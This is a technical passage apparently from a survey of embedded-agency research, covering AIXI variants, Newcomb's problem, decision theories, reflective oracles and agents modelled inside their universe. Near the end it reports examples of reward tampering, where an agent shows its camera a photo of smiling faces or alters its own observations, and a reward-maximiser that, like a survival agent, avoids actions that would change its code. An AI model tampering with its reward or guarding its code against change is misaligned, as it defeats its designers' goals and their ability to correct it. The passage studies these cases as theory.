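AIXI has more influence over a predictor than over an inspector, because the predictor is trying to foresee AIXI's actions. If AIXI would act differently, the prediction would be different too. The remaining question is whether AIXI's formula ever gives it a reason to act in the way the predictor rewards.

### Newcomb's problem with closed boxes

The standard example of being predicted is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box whose contents it can't see. It may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

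One argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so the transparent box adds 1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. An argument for taking only the opaque box is that agents who do so usually end up with a million. In a 2009 survey of 931 respondents, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% taking one.

Now let AIXI play many rounds against a perfect predictor. In each round it chooses, and the next percept reveals what it received. A very simple environment fits everything it observes:

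| Action | Next reward |
|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 |

The predictor fills the box before AIXI chooses, but AIXI sees the contents only afterwards. The problem can therefore be modelled as an environment that takes the action as input and then outputs the matching amount. Bell and colleagues make the same observation about a predictor with a fixed accuracy below 100%, as long as the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary environment whose reward depends on the action, with some noise, covers this case.

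The predictor's computing power doesn't matter either. Only something more powerful than a computer could predict AIXI, but the environment in the table doesn't need to predict AIXI's action because it receives the action as an input.

AIXI will usually learn to take one box. One rival hypothesis is that a coin toss determines whether the opaque box is filled in each round. Once AIXI has tried both options, every further round in which the contents match its choice halves the weight of this hypothesis relative to the one in the table. Ten such rounds reduce the ratio by a factor of 1,024.

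If AIXI has taken only the opaque box from the start, it has always found a million there, and it may give some probability to the hypothesis that the box is always full. Taking both boxes would then earn an extra 1,000 in each remaining round if that hypothesis is right. If the table is right, taking both once costs 999,000. When AIXI gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, trying both boxes is worthwhile only if more than 999 rounds remain. Otherwise, it keeps taking only the opaque box and doesn't learn whether the box is always full.

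### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, AIXI sees whether the large one contains the million before it chooses. If the predictor fills the large box only when AIXI would take that box alone on seeing it full, then AIXI's percept depends on an action it has not yet taken.

Hutter's environments do not allow this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses a definition of them in which the machine that computes percept $e_t$ has read the actions only up to $a_t$. If $e_t$ shows the boxes, the choice between them is $a_{t+1}$, which the machine has not yet read.

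Two policies can behave identically until they see a full box, after which one takes only the large box and the other takes both. The predictor shows the first policy a full box and the second an empty one. In an environment as Hutter defines it, the probability of seeing a full box depends only on the history, which is the same for both policies up to that point. That probability would have to be 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so no single environment reproduces the game for both. The corresponding proof for the two-cell game needed two programs with the same policy. Here the policies differ, so the model can fail even when the observer responds only to behaviour.

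Folding the effects of being predicted into the environment still works for one policy at a time. "The large box is always full" describes what an agent following the first policy sees, and "the large box is always empty" describes what an agent following the second sees. AIXI may learn either description, depending on how it would respond to a full box.

In the last round, AIXI would take both boxes. Under any hypothesis in which each box pays out its contents, taking both when the large box is full yields 1,001,000, while taking only the large one yields 1,000,000. The predictor foresees this choice and leaves the large box empty, so AIXI gets 1,000. A program that would take only the large box gets 1,000,000.

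In earlier rounds, the outcome depends on AIXI's starting weights, which further experience may never correct. AIXI might start out believing that the large box is full only if it took that box alone in the round before. On seeing a full box, it would then give up 1,000 to secure a million in the next round. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, which AIXI takes as confirmation. The belief is wrong about the cause, but it earns AIXI a million per round until the end. If AIXI instead started out believing that the contents have nothing to do with its choices, it would take both boxes on seeing the large one full. The predictor would then leave the large box empty in every round, and AIXI would earn 1,000 each time. Its experience would fit this belief too.

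### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have two main theories of how to choose in problems like Newcomb's. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the action that gives the most reason to expect a good outcome. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to agents that act over many turns.

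Their model adds a hidden state $s$, which contains information about the agent that the agent itself cannot see, such as what a predictor has concluded about it. The hidden state affects the percepts and also helps to predict the agent's own actions. For a single choice, let $u(e)$ be the value of outcome $e$. The two theories then give an action $a$ the values

$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_{s,e} P(s \mid a)\,P(e \mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

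$$V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_{s,e} P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

Evidential and causal decision theory differ only in whether the action changes the agent's belief about the hidden state. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the opaque box is full with probability 1/2 before the agent considers its action, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential theory, the expected value is 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Under causal theory, it is 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

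Everitt and colleagues argue that a dualist theory of choice cannot properly express this problem, because it needs a probability for each outcome given each action, and the story doesn't determine which probability to use. They also describe a step much like the construction of $\mu_p$, in which a modeller sums over the hidden states so that only the probabilities of actions and percepts remain. The evidential agent's choices don't change. The causal agent no longer has a hidden state to hold fixed, so it agrees with an evidential agent that considers one action at a time, and takes one box. In the closed-box game, AIXI arrives at this simplified model by itself, because it learns only how percepts follow from histories and actions. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what to include in the hidden state.

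Evidential theory has two versions when an agent acts over many turns. One treats only the next action as evidence, while the other treats the agent's whole future policy that way. Causal theory has only one version, because a causal agent learns nothing about the hidden state from what it plans to do. Everitt and colleagues programmed all three and tested them on five problems.

| Problem | Evidence from next action | Evidence from whole policy | Causal |
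|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten with a doctor | Sees doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Sees doctor, pets |

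The contract costs 300,000 and makes the agent pay 2,000 if it later takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, because signing will then cause the predictor to expect the agent to take one box. The causal agent gets about 700,000, while the evidential agents get the million without a contract.

In the kitten problems, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people do it more often. Evidential agents refuse to pet the kitten because doing so would be evidence that they are infected. When the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, the agent that considers its whole policy doesn't see the doctor, because it already knows that it would not pet a kitten and takes this as evidence that it is probably healthy.

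Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its agents end up better off. By that standard, causal theory does badly in the Newcomb problems and evidential theory does badly in the kitten problem, so they accept neither as a final answer. The Newcomb version that lets agents look at the contents first is the closest to transparent boxes. Evidential agents avoid looking because once they knew the contents, their action would no longer be evidence about anything they care about, and they would take both boxes. If agents had to look, all three would take both boxes, as AIXI does in the last round.

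### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

These agents start with an accurate model of their problem. Bell and colleagues studied simpler agents that have to learn by trial and error, in environments where rewards may depend on the policy as well as the action. Their main example is a self-driving car. A test car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days, and the data favour careful driving. Once many such cars are on the road and known to be timid, other drivers cut in front of them, and their journeys take longer than in the test.

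In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $x$ with which the agent takes one box, but not how the agent's random choice will turn out in a given round. It fills the opaque box with the same probability $x$. With the payoffs used above, the average rewards are

$$R(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,x, \qquad R(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,x + 1{,}000$$

At any given $x$, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more than taking one. A learner that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward will therefore take both more often, which lowers $x$ and reduces the reward for either action. If it settles while still trying each action occasionally, it ends with $x$ near 0 and earns about 1,000 per round, whereas always taking one box would earn 1,000,000.

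A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues proved more generally that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting could settle on taking one box, because it no longer collects the data that would lead it to switch.

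Some learners never settle on a policy when their environment responds to that policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who knows the traveller's policy, waits in the city where he expects to find him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random experiments, so it cannot settle on equal odds. Another type always chooses at random but favours actions with higher estimates more strongly over time. In experiments on a variant where dying in Aleppo is less bad, this second type reliably found the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided that its choices became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never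 settle. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, both types kept switching between moves in the reported runs.

AIXI avoids the trap in the closed-box game because it doesn't choose at random. A predictor that knows AIXI's policy also knows what AIXI will do next, so the contents always match the choice, and AIXI can learn that taking one box pays a million. The learners in these experiments are also much simpler than AIXI, since they estimate the value of each action without modelling their environment.

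Bell and colleagues mention another approach, in which an agent learns to predict its expected reward from its whole policy. In principle, such an agent could find that always taking one box earns more than always taking both. It could also recognise that leaving the 1,000 behind is the better policy when the boxes are transparent. But it would give the same value to any two programs that compute the same policy, so it would have no reason to choose the layout that Omega looks for in Rob's registers.

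## Do versions of AIXI that model their own actions close the gap?

The game with transparent boxes depends on a connection between what AIXI sees now and what it will do later. AIXI's environments cannot represent that connection because they predict its percepts but not its actions.

Researchers have since designed agents that treat their own actions as something the rules of the world could produce. Suppose an agent controls a robot that occasionally presses a button, and a light comes on after each press. An environment in Hutter's sense only has to predict the light. In most of the newer designs, the agent also assigns a probability to each press, perhaps by simulating the robot and the calculation that chooses its next movement.

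An agent that models its own actions faces two difficulties. Its calculation may be too powerful for any of its hypotheses to simulate, and even if it can predict its next action, it still needs a way to compare that action with the alternatives.

### Joint AIXI

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) recalls that when he began working with Hutter, he had the idea of applying Solomonoff's method to the whole record of actions and percepts. He thought this solved the problem, but he now considers the result a worse theory of intelligence. He and Hutter analysed the resulting agent, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

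Let $\nu_i$ be a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible record, and let $w_i$ be its starting weight. Joint AIXI's beliefs are the weighted sum

$$\xi(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t) := \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)$$

After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it gives the next percept $e$ the probability

$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi(h,a)}\;\nu_i(e\mid h,a)$$

The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis $i$. It is larger if the hypothesis assigned a high probability to the actions in the record, including the one the agent is now considering. In AIXI, only the percepts change the weights.

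For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses the right button 90% of the time, and both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses right 10% of the time, and both buttons give a reward of 0. AIXI would expect 0.5 from either button. Joint AIXI treats pressing right as evidence for the first hypothesis, so it expects 0.9 from right and 0.1 from left. It therefore presses right, although the choice doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. Evidential agents refuse to pet the kitten for the same reason.

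Joint AIXI otherwise plans like AIXI, by assuming it will take the best available action on each later turn. It does not treat those planned actions as evidence about the percepts that come before them.

### A world that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter examined how joint AIXI would learn the simplest possible environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. AIXI's hypothesis class contains this environment with positive weight, so the probability it gives to the correct rewards never falls below that weight, whatever actions it takes.

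Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's method can fail to learn a sequence in which every second digit copies the one before it, if an adversary chooses the other digits. If the adversary's digits are the actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. For instance, if it gives the correct reward a probability of 0.9 or less on infinitely many turns, the product of its probabilities over all turns approaches zero.

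Normalisation, a small change to the calculation, fixes this. It divides each percept's probability by the total for all possible percepts, so that no probability is missing. If the correct reward has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, the correct one rises to 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter showed that with this change, the agent's predictions become correct in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, but nobody has settled the question.

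Together, the two results show that joint AIXI's fault in the copying world is that it keeps assigning probability to receiving no percept at all, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. It does not come to expect the wrong reward, whose probability becomes negligible compared with that of the correct one even before normalisation.

The adversary is an artificial assumption. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI is more powerful than its hypotheses, so no theorem limits the actions it might take. They point out that joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence. For example, if it settled on action 1 in the copying world, the whole record would be computable, and by Solomonoff's theorem it would learn to predict its rewards. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI behaves well in ordinary environments.

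They also describe a variant that updates the weights of its hypotheses using only percepts, as AIXI does, but each hypothesis may still treat actions as evidence in its own predictions. This variant always gives the correct percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives them, so it learns the copying world whatever actions it takes.

### A device that can answer questions about itself

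Joint AIXI's main problem is that its own actions may lie outside its hypothesis class. Giving the hypotheses more computing power does not help if the agent then needs even more. Nor could programs consult a device that always correctly predicts what any program will output, including programs that use the device, because a program could ask about itself and do the opposite.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this contradiction in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query consists of a program, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and no if that probability is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

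A program can ask the oracle whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would never output 1. Always answering no would also be wrong, since the program would then always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule permits any answer. Fallenstein et al. proved that an oracle can follow the rule for all queries at once.

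Later that year, researchers at MIRI, including Soares, used such an oracle to construct reflective AIXI. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a randomized program with access to the oracle can compute. The oracle also supplies a percept whenever a program might fail to output one, so the percept probabilities sum to one.

The agent uses the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose two actions have values $V_1$ and $V_2$ between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

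$$\frac{V_1 - V_2 + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the better action. If the values are equal, the probability is one half and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. Choosing an action therefore takes no more power than the environments have. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that the hypothesis class contains environments inhabited by other agents of the same kind.

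### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree, and the evader wins 1 if they differ. Suppose each player knows the other's program, consults the oracle about it, and plays the best response.

If the evader were more likely to show heads than tails, the oracle would have to report this, and the matcher would always show heads. The evader, predicting the matcher in the same way, would then always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming the evader favours tails also leads to a contradiction, so the evader must show heads exactly half the time. The matcher must do the same, because the evader would exploit any preference.

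The oracle's random answers produce these odds. The oracle answers different queries independently, so neither player can find out in advance which coin the other will show. Each wins half the time and neither could do better by changing strategy alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Two agents of equal power can therefore predict each other correctly without either simulating the other forever.

### Approximating the oracle

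Leike and colleagues also proved that a computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle. Their algorithm lists all queries and assigns provisional answer probabilities to the first few. It runs the programs in those queries for a limited number of steps and rejects any assignment that their outputs already contradict. It then adds another query, allows more steps and uses finer probabilities. If no consistent extension remains, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the early choices eventually stop changing.

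Reflective AIXI is therefore limit-computable, unlike AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a considerable advantage, but add that reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation.

Correct predictions don't guarantee good play. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the evader always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always showing heads. Neither agent changes its behaviour, because each starts out strongly believing that any departure from its pattern will earn 0 reward forever. Leike and colleagues propose Thompson sampling as a remedy. An agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to converge on nearly optimal responses to each other.

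The 2016 paper asserted that ordinary Bayesian agents would approach an equilibrium when they know the game and play it repeatedly, but it did not construct the necessary class of strategies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) constructed such a class and proved the result, without requiring the players to know that the others are Bayesian. They also extended reflective oracles from yes-or-no outputs to any finite set of actions and percepts. However, all the players must use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents in the real world. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture.

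Reflective AIXI is still dualistic. Its environments can contain rivals that predict it perfectly, but the environments still receive its actions as inputs, just as AIXI's do.

### Self-AIXI

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) made an agent predict its own actions because they wanted a theory of a method used in practice by programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. These programs search through many possible continuations, then train a neural network to predict the moves that the search recommends. Later searches can rely on the network and examine fewer moves.

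Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. Let $\xi$ be its prediction of percepts and $\zeta$ its prediction of its own actions. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI looks for the best action on every future turn, whereas Self-AIXI does so only for the present one. Each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted, and it learns from these choices, so its predictions of itself can improve over time.

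Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, on two main conditions. The policy hypotheses must include Self-AIXI's own policy, and the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly it can misjudge the situations its untried actions would lead to. They conjectured that the second condition usually holds. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

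The Self-AIXI paper did not give a large set of policies that satisfies the condition on Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using a reflective oracle, but left the off-policy condition unchanged. Wyeth thinks that condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example where it fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and can swim well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

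Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0. If Self-AIXI gives itself a 40% chance of swimming once it has jumped, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays. It would in fact swim if it jumped, but by staying it never learns this. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, because its formula assumes it will take the best action on the later turn. That assumption helps here, but it would be wrong if something in the water could take over the agent's movements.

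### Evidential choice with a reflective oracle

The agent Wyeth proposes combines these ideas. It has a single set of hypotheses about the whole record, like joint AIXI. The hypotheses may consult a reflective oracle, so they include worlds that compute the agent exactly. Like Self-AIXI, it optimises only its present action and predicts the later ones. In this agent, which Wyeth calls self-reflective AIXI, the choice is

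$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h,a\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ is the expected value under its beliefs, $t$ is the present turn, and the numbers $\gamma_i$ give less weight to distant rewards. Because its own behaviour now lies in its hypothesis class, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies, and its predictions become accurate along the path it takes.

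Self-AIXI separates the agent from its environment, and self-reflective AIXI does not. Wyeth argues that with a reflective oracle, their beliefs differ by at most a constant factor. One can split a joint hypothesis into a rule for the actions and a rule for the percepts, and combine any two such rules into a joint hypothesis. Self-AIXI therefore starts with a bias toward separation but can learn from experience that it is embedded, just as self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not.

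Predicting its own later actions helps the agent deal with interference. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident, where radiation in some rooms disrupts its processor and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning the corridor earns 0.5 per turn. In a radioactive room, the right movement earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, but radiation spoils four movements out of five. AIXI would keep going back into the room, expecting 1 each time because it plans to move correctly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its record of past actions that it moves correctly in that room only one time in five, so it expects 0.2 and stays in the corridor.

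Off-policy AIXI handles such faults by keeping track of what it would have chosen. It does better than self-reflective AIXI when a fault always swaps left and right, because it can learn to choose left to go right. Self-reflective AIXI records only what the robot did, so it keeps choosing right and going left. Wyeth accepts this behavior because he thinks a theory of choice should identify the action that the agent wants to happen.

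Wyeth also responds to Soares's Heating Up game. He argues that an approximation of AIXI will learn the effects of heat if it can choose which calculations to run. If it cannot choose, the game is unfair, though the agent will still learn to predict that it heats up. He proposes a better example, in which the heat damages the processor and leads to mistakes in the agent's later decisions. AIXI would not foresee those mistakes, because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

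Two parts of the proposal remain unfinished. Wyeth tried to prove that the agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain it will keep following its own rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. He also asks how the agent would behave if it read its own source code, which nobody has worked out. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, so its estimates for the alternatives would depend on events it considers extremely unlikely. The formula would still be defined, because the agent never gives those events a probability of exactly zero.

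### Learning from one's own resemblance to others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, develops joint prediction into a theory of how agents interact. Its agents consider universes that each contain the agent and everything around it, so an agent's own decision can be evidence about what a similar agent will do.

Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own, and believes the other will cooperate with probability $c$, expects $2c$ from cooperating and $2c+1$ from defecting, so it defects. Suppose instead that the agent believes the other will make the same choice as it does with probability $s$, whichever choice it makes. It then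 expects $2s$ from cooperating and $3-2s$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is above three quarters.

The preference for simple hypotheses gives an agent some reason to expect such similarity. Suppose two agents each have a 100-bit program. A universe with two unrelated programs needs 200 bits, but a universe with two copies of the same program may need only 110, ten of them for the instruction to copy. The universe with copies therefore gets $2^{90}$ times the weight of any single universe with unrelated programs. But there are so many more unrelated pairs that copies start with only about a thousandth of the total weight. If unrelated programs make the same choice half the time, ten matching choices in a row make copies and unrelated programs about equally likely.

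*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that Solomonoff's weights always create some connection of this kind between an agent's policy and its surroundings. The paper's agents can infer from what they observe that they resemble each other, whereas earlier theories of cooperation between similar agents often assumed that the agents could read each other's code.

The main convergence theorem requires each agent to give the true universe positive weight in its beliefs. Meulemans and his co-authors meet this condition with a reflective oracle, while keeping every computable universe in the hypothesis class. They prove that the agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as possible given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. This does not guarantee cooperation, because two copies that always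 defect could each believe that the other would have defected anyway, and they would never see evidence against this belief.

### Prediction, inspection and heat

These designs help most when something in the environment predicts the agent. A joint hypothesis can contain the predictor, the boxes and the agent, so it can connect a full box with the agent's later decision to take only that box. Joint AIXI can do this only for agents weaker than itself, since no hypothesis in its class is known to compute joint AIXI. A reflective oracle removes this limit. Self-AIXI has to split a joint hypothesis between its model of the environment and its model of itself. Reflective AIXI can represent a predictor as powerful as itself, but its environments receive its actions from outside, so each environment reproduces the transparent-box game for only one policy.

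None of the designs wins the last round of that game. They all take account of what they have already seen, so, like AIXI, they would take both boxes after seeing that the large one is full. An action can improve the result an agent expects from a prediction only while the agent hasn't seen that result, as with closed boxes or a twin who moves at the same time.

Code inspection is harder for these versions of AIXI to handle. Suppose a universe may run either of two programs with the same policy, and Omega rewards only one of them. Because both programs assign the same probabilities to the next action after any history, the agent's action is no evidence about which program it is running. The action also cannot change the program.

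If the policies differ, an action can be evidence about the code without changing it. In the Precommitment game, suppose Rob is equally likely to be running either of two programs. One has the required layout and always drops its cargo. The other lacks that layout and drops its cargo 20% of the time. Dropping the cargo raises the probability that Rob has the required layout from 1/2 to 5/6. An evidential agent may drop the cargo for this reason, but the command doesn't change the other registers. If Rob lacks the required layout, Omega still keeps its own cargo.

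A joint hypothesis can also describe how a machine warms up and how the heat affects its later actions. Agents that predict their later actions can then avoid tasks that would overheat them, while joint AIXI and reflective AIXI still assume that they will act well afterwards. But in every design, a fixed formula determines the calculation before each action. An approximation that runs this calculation in full on Rob's machine would therefore lose the Heating Up game for the same reason as AIXItl.

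In the table, "partly" means that the agent's action counts only while the result of the prediction is unseen.

| Design | Represents being predicted | Controls it | Represents code inspection | Controls it | Represents heat | Controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | One policy at a time | Partly | One program at a time | No | One program at a time | No |
| Joint AIXI | For weaker agents | Partly | For weaker agents | No | For weaker agents | No |
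| Reflective AIXI | One policy at a time | Partly | One program at a time | No | One program at a time | No |
| Self-AIXI, with an oracle | Yes, across two models | Partly | Yes, across two models | No | Yes, across two models | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Embedded universal agents, with an oracle | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |

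## What happens when the agent is defined as a part of the universe?

Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own actions, but its designer still has to decide which events in the world count as actions and which as percepts. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, and they don't determine whether the voltage on a particular wire is an output. Some researchers have therefore dropped the fixed interface and defined the agent as a part of the universe, subject to the same laws as everything else.

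### No inputs or outputs in physics

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) starts from this objection. Modern physics gives no observer a special place, so a physical theory alone doesn't predict what a particular agent will see. The agent also needs bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into percepts, such as the brightness of a camera's pixels, and actions into physical events, such as signals to a robot's arm. The program $E$, which fed AIXI's actions into a simulated universe through an output port, contained such rules.

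Bridge rules make a hypothesis longer. This may matter little for Solomonoff's method, which can learn a kilobyte of rules after about a kilobyte's worth of wrong predictions. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners may make far more mistakes. For example, if an agent gets a reward only for entering a password of $n$ binary digits, the password adds about $n$ bits to the description of the environment, but finding it takes on the order of $2^n$ attempts, or about a million for twenty digits.

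The larger difficulty for side channels is that bridge rules fix in advance which physical events count as actions. If the rules include only the signals to the arm, a hypothesis can describe the processor's heat in full detail, but the agent still can't choose how much heat to give off.

### Finding and scoring an agent

Soares asked in 2015 how an agent can learn about the universe that contains it and change that universe to achieve its goals. He called this the naturalised interaction problem. He used the prize box with a thermometer to show that stating the problem precisely requires finding the agent in the world, saying what it could have done, and scoring the outcome.

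Nobody knows how to do the first of these in general. Most Turing machines don't contain the agent being tested, so it would be strange to test it against all of them, as the Legg-Hutter score does. One could test it only in worlds that contain it, but Soares reports that attempts to define what it means for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm have run into difficulty. The set of worlds should also include the real one, which present-day physics may describe incorrectly.

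When an agent is part of the universe, it is hard to say what it could have done, just as it is for Emmy with the actions she doesn't take. AIXI can run an environment on any sequence of actions, but a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent allows only one course of events.

Scoring is also hard, because most goals concern the world rather than the agent's observations. Soares imagines an agent rewarded whenever smiling faces appear in its video stream. A very capable agent could put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. Scoring the world directly would avoid this. For instance, to measure how much diamond there is, one could count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But if the world is given as a Turing machine, someone has to work out which patterns in the machine represent atoms. Soares calls this problem ontology identification.

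### A world that reads and rewrites the agent's code

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring moved the agent into its environment one part at a time, beginning with two companion papers in 2011. In one, the environment could read the agent's code. In the other, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment could also rewrite it.

In this model, the agent's output on each turn includes the program it proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the program the agent will actually run, which may be different. AIXI plans as if it will always take the best action later, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents work out what the program they receive would do. If dropping an anvil would replace that program with one that always outputs 0, they take this into account when deciding whether to drop the anvil.

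Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a survival agent, which scores 1 on every turn when its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. Suppose action 0 has just erased its program for one turn. If the agent assigns a high enough probability to action 0 always doing this, it never chooses action 0 again, even if the danger has passed.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that can alter its own observations and so give itself the highest possible reward on every turn. The only remaining threat to its reward is a change to its code. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

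This agent can control readable code, because the code passes through the interface as part of its output. In the Precommitment game, it could propose the program that Omega looks for. The setup still leaves out heat and running time, because an infinitely fast device outside the world runs the agent's code.

### A world that alters memories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring protected the agent's code and let the environment change its memory instead. AIXI relies on its memory for everything it knows about its environment.

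An agent can sometimes detect a false memory. If the record contains an action that its program would not have chosen, something has changed the record. But an environment can change the record without leaving such an action. For example, it might let the record grow for ten turns, delete the last five, and change the last remaining observation. The agent would have chosen every action left in the record, so it notices nothing. A reliable clock would reveal the missing turns, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can deceive a reward-maximising agent even if it has one.

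Memory changes also affect which agents do best. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same short memory at the end of every turn. From the third turn on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from its action on turn 2, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent such as AIXI chooses the same action whenever its memory is the same, so it gets no reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin on every turn gets the reward about half the time.

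In Hutter's model, some deterministic agent always does at least as well as any agent that chooses at random. This is no longer true once the environment can change what the agent remembers.

### The agent as bits in the universe's computation

In their other 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring put both the agent's code and its memory into the environment and had the environment, rather than an outside device, run the agent. They suggest imagining a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other. The agent has no input tape, output tape or processor of its own.

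They no longer need separate symbols for actions and observations, because either would just be a change somewhere in the world. Their definition of the best agent is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\,\in\,\Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_1\dots\pi_{t-1}) := \sum_{\pi_t\,\in\,\Pi}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1\dots\pi_{t-1})\,\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\dots\pi_t) + V(\pi_1\dots\pi_t)\Big]$$

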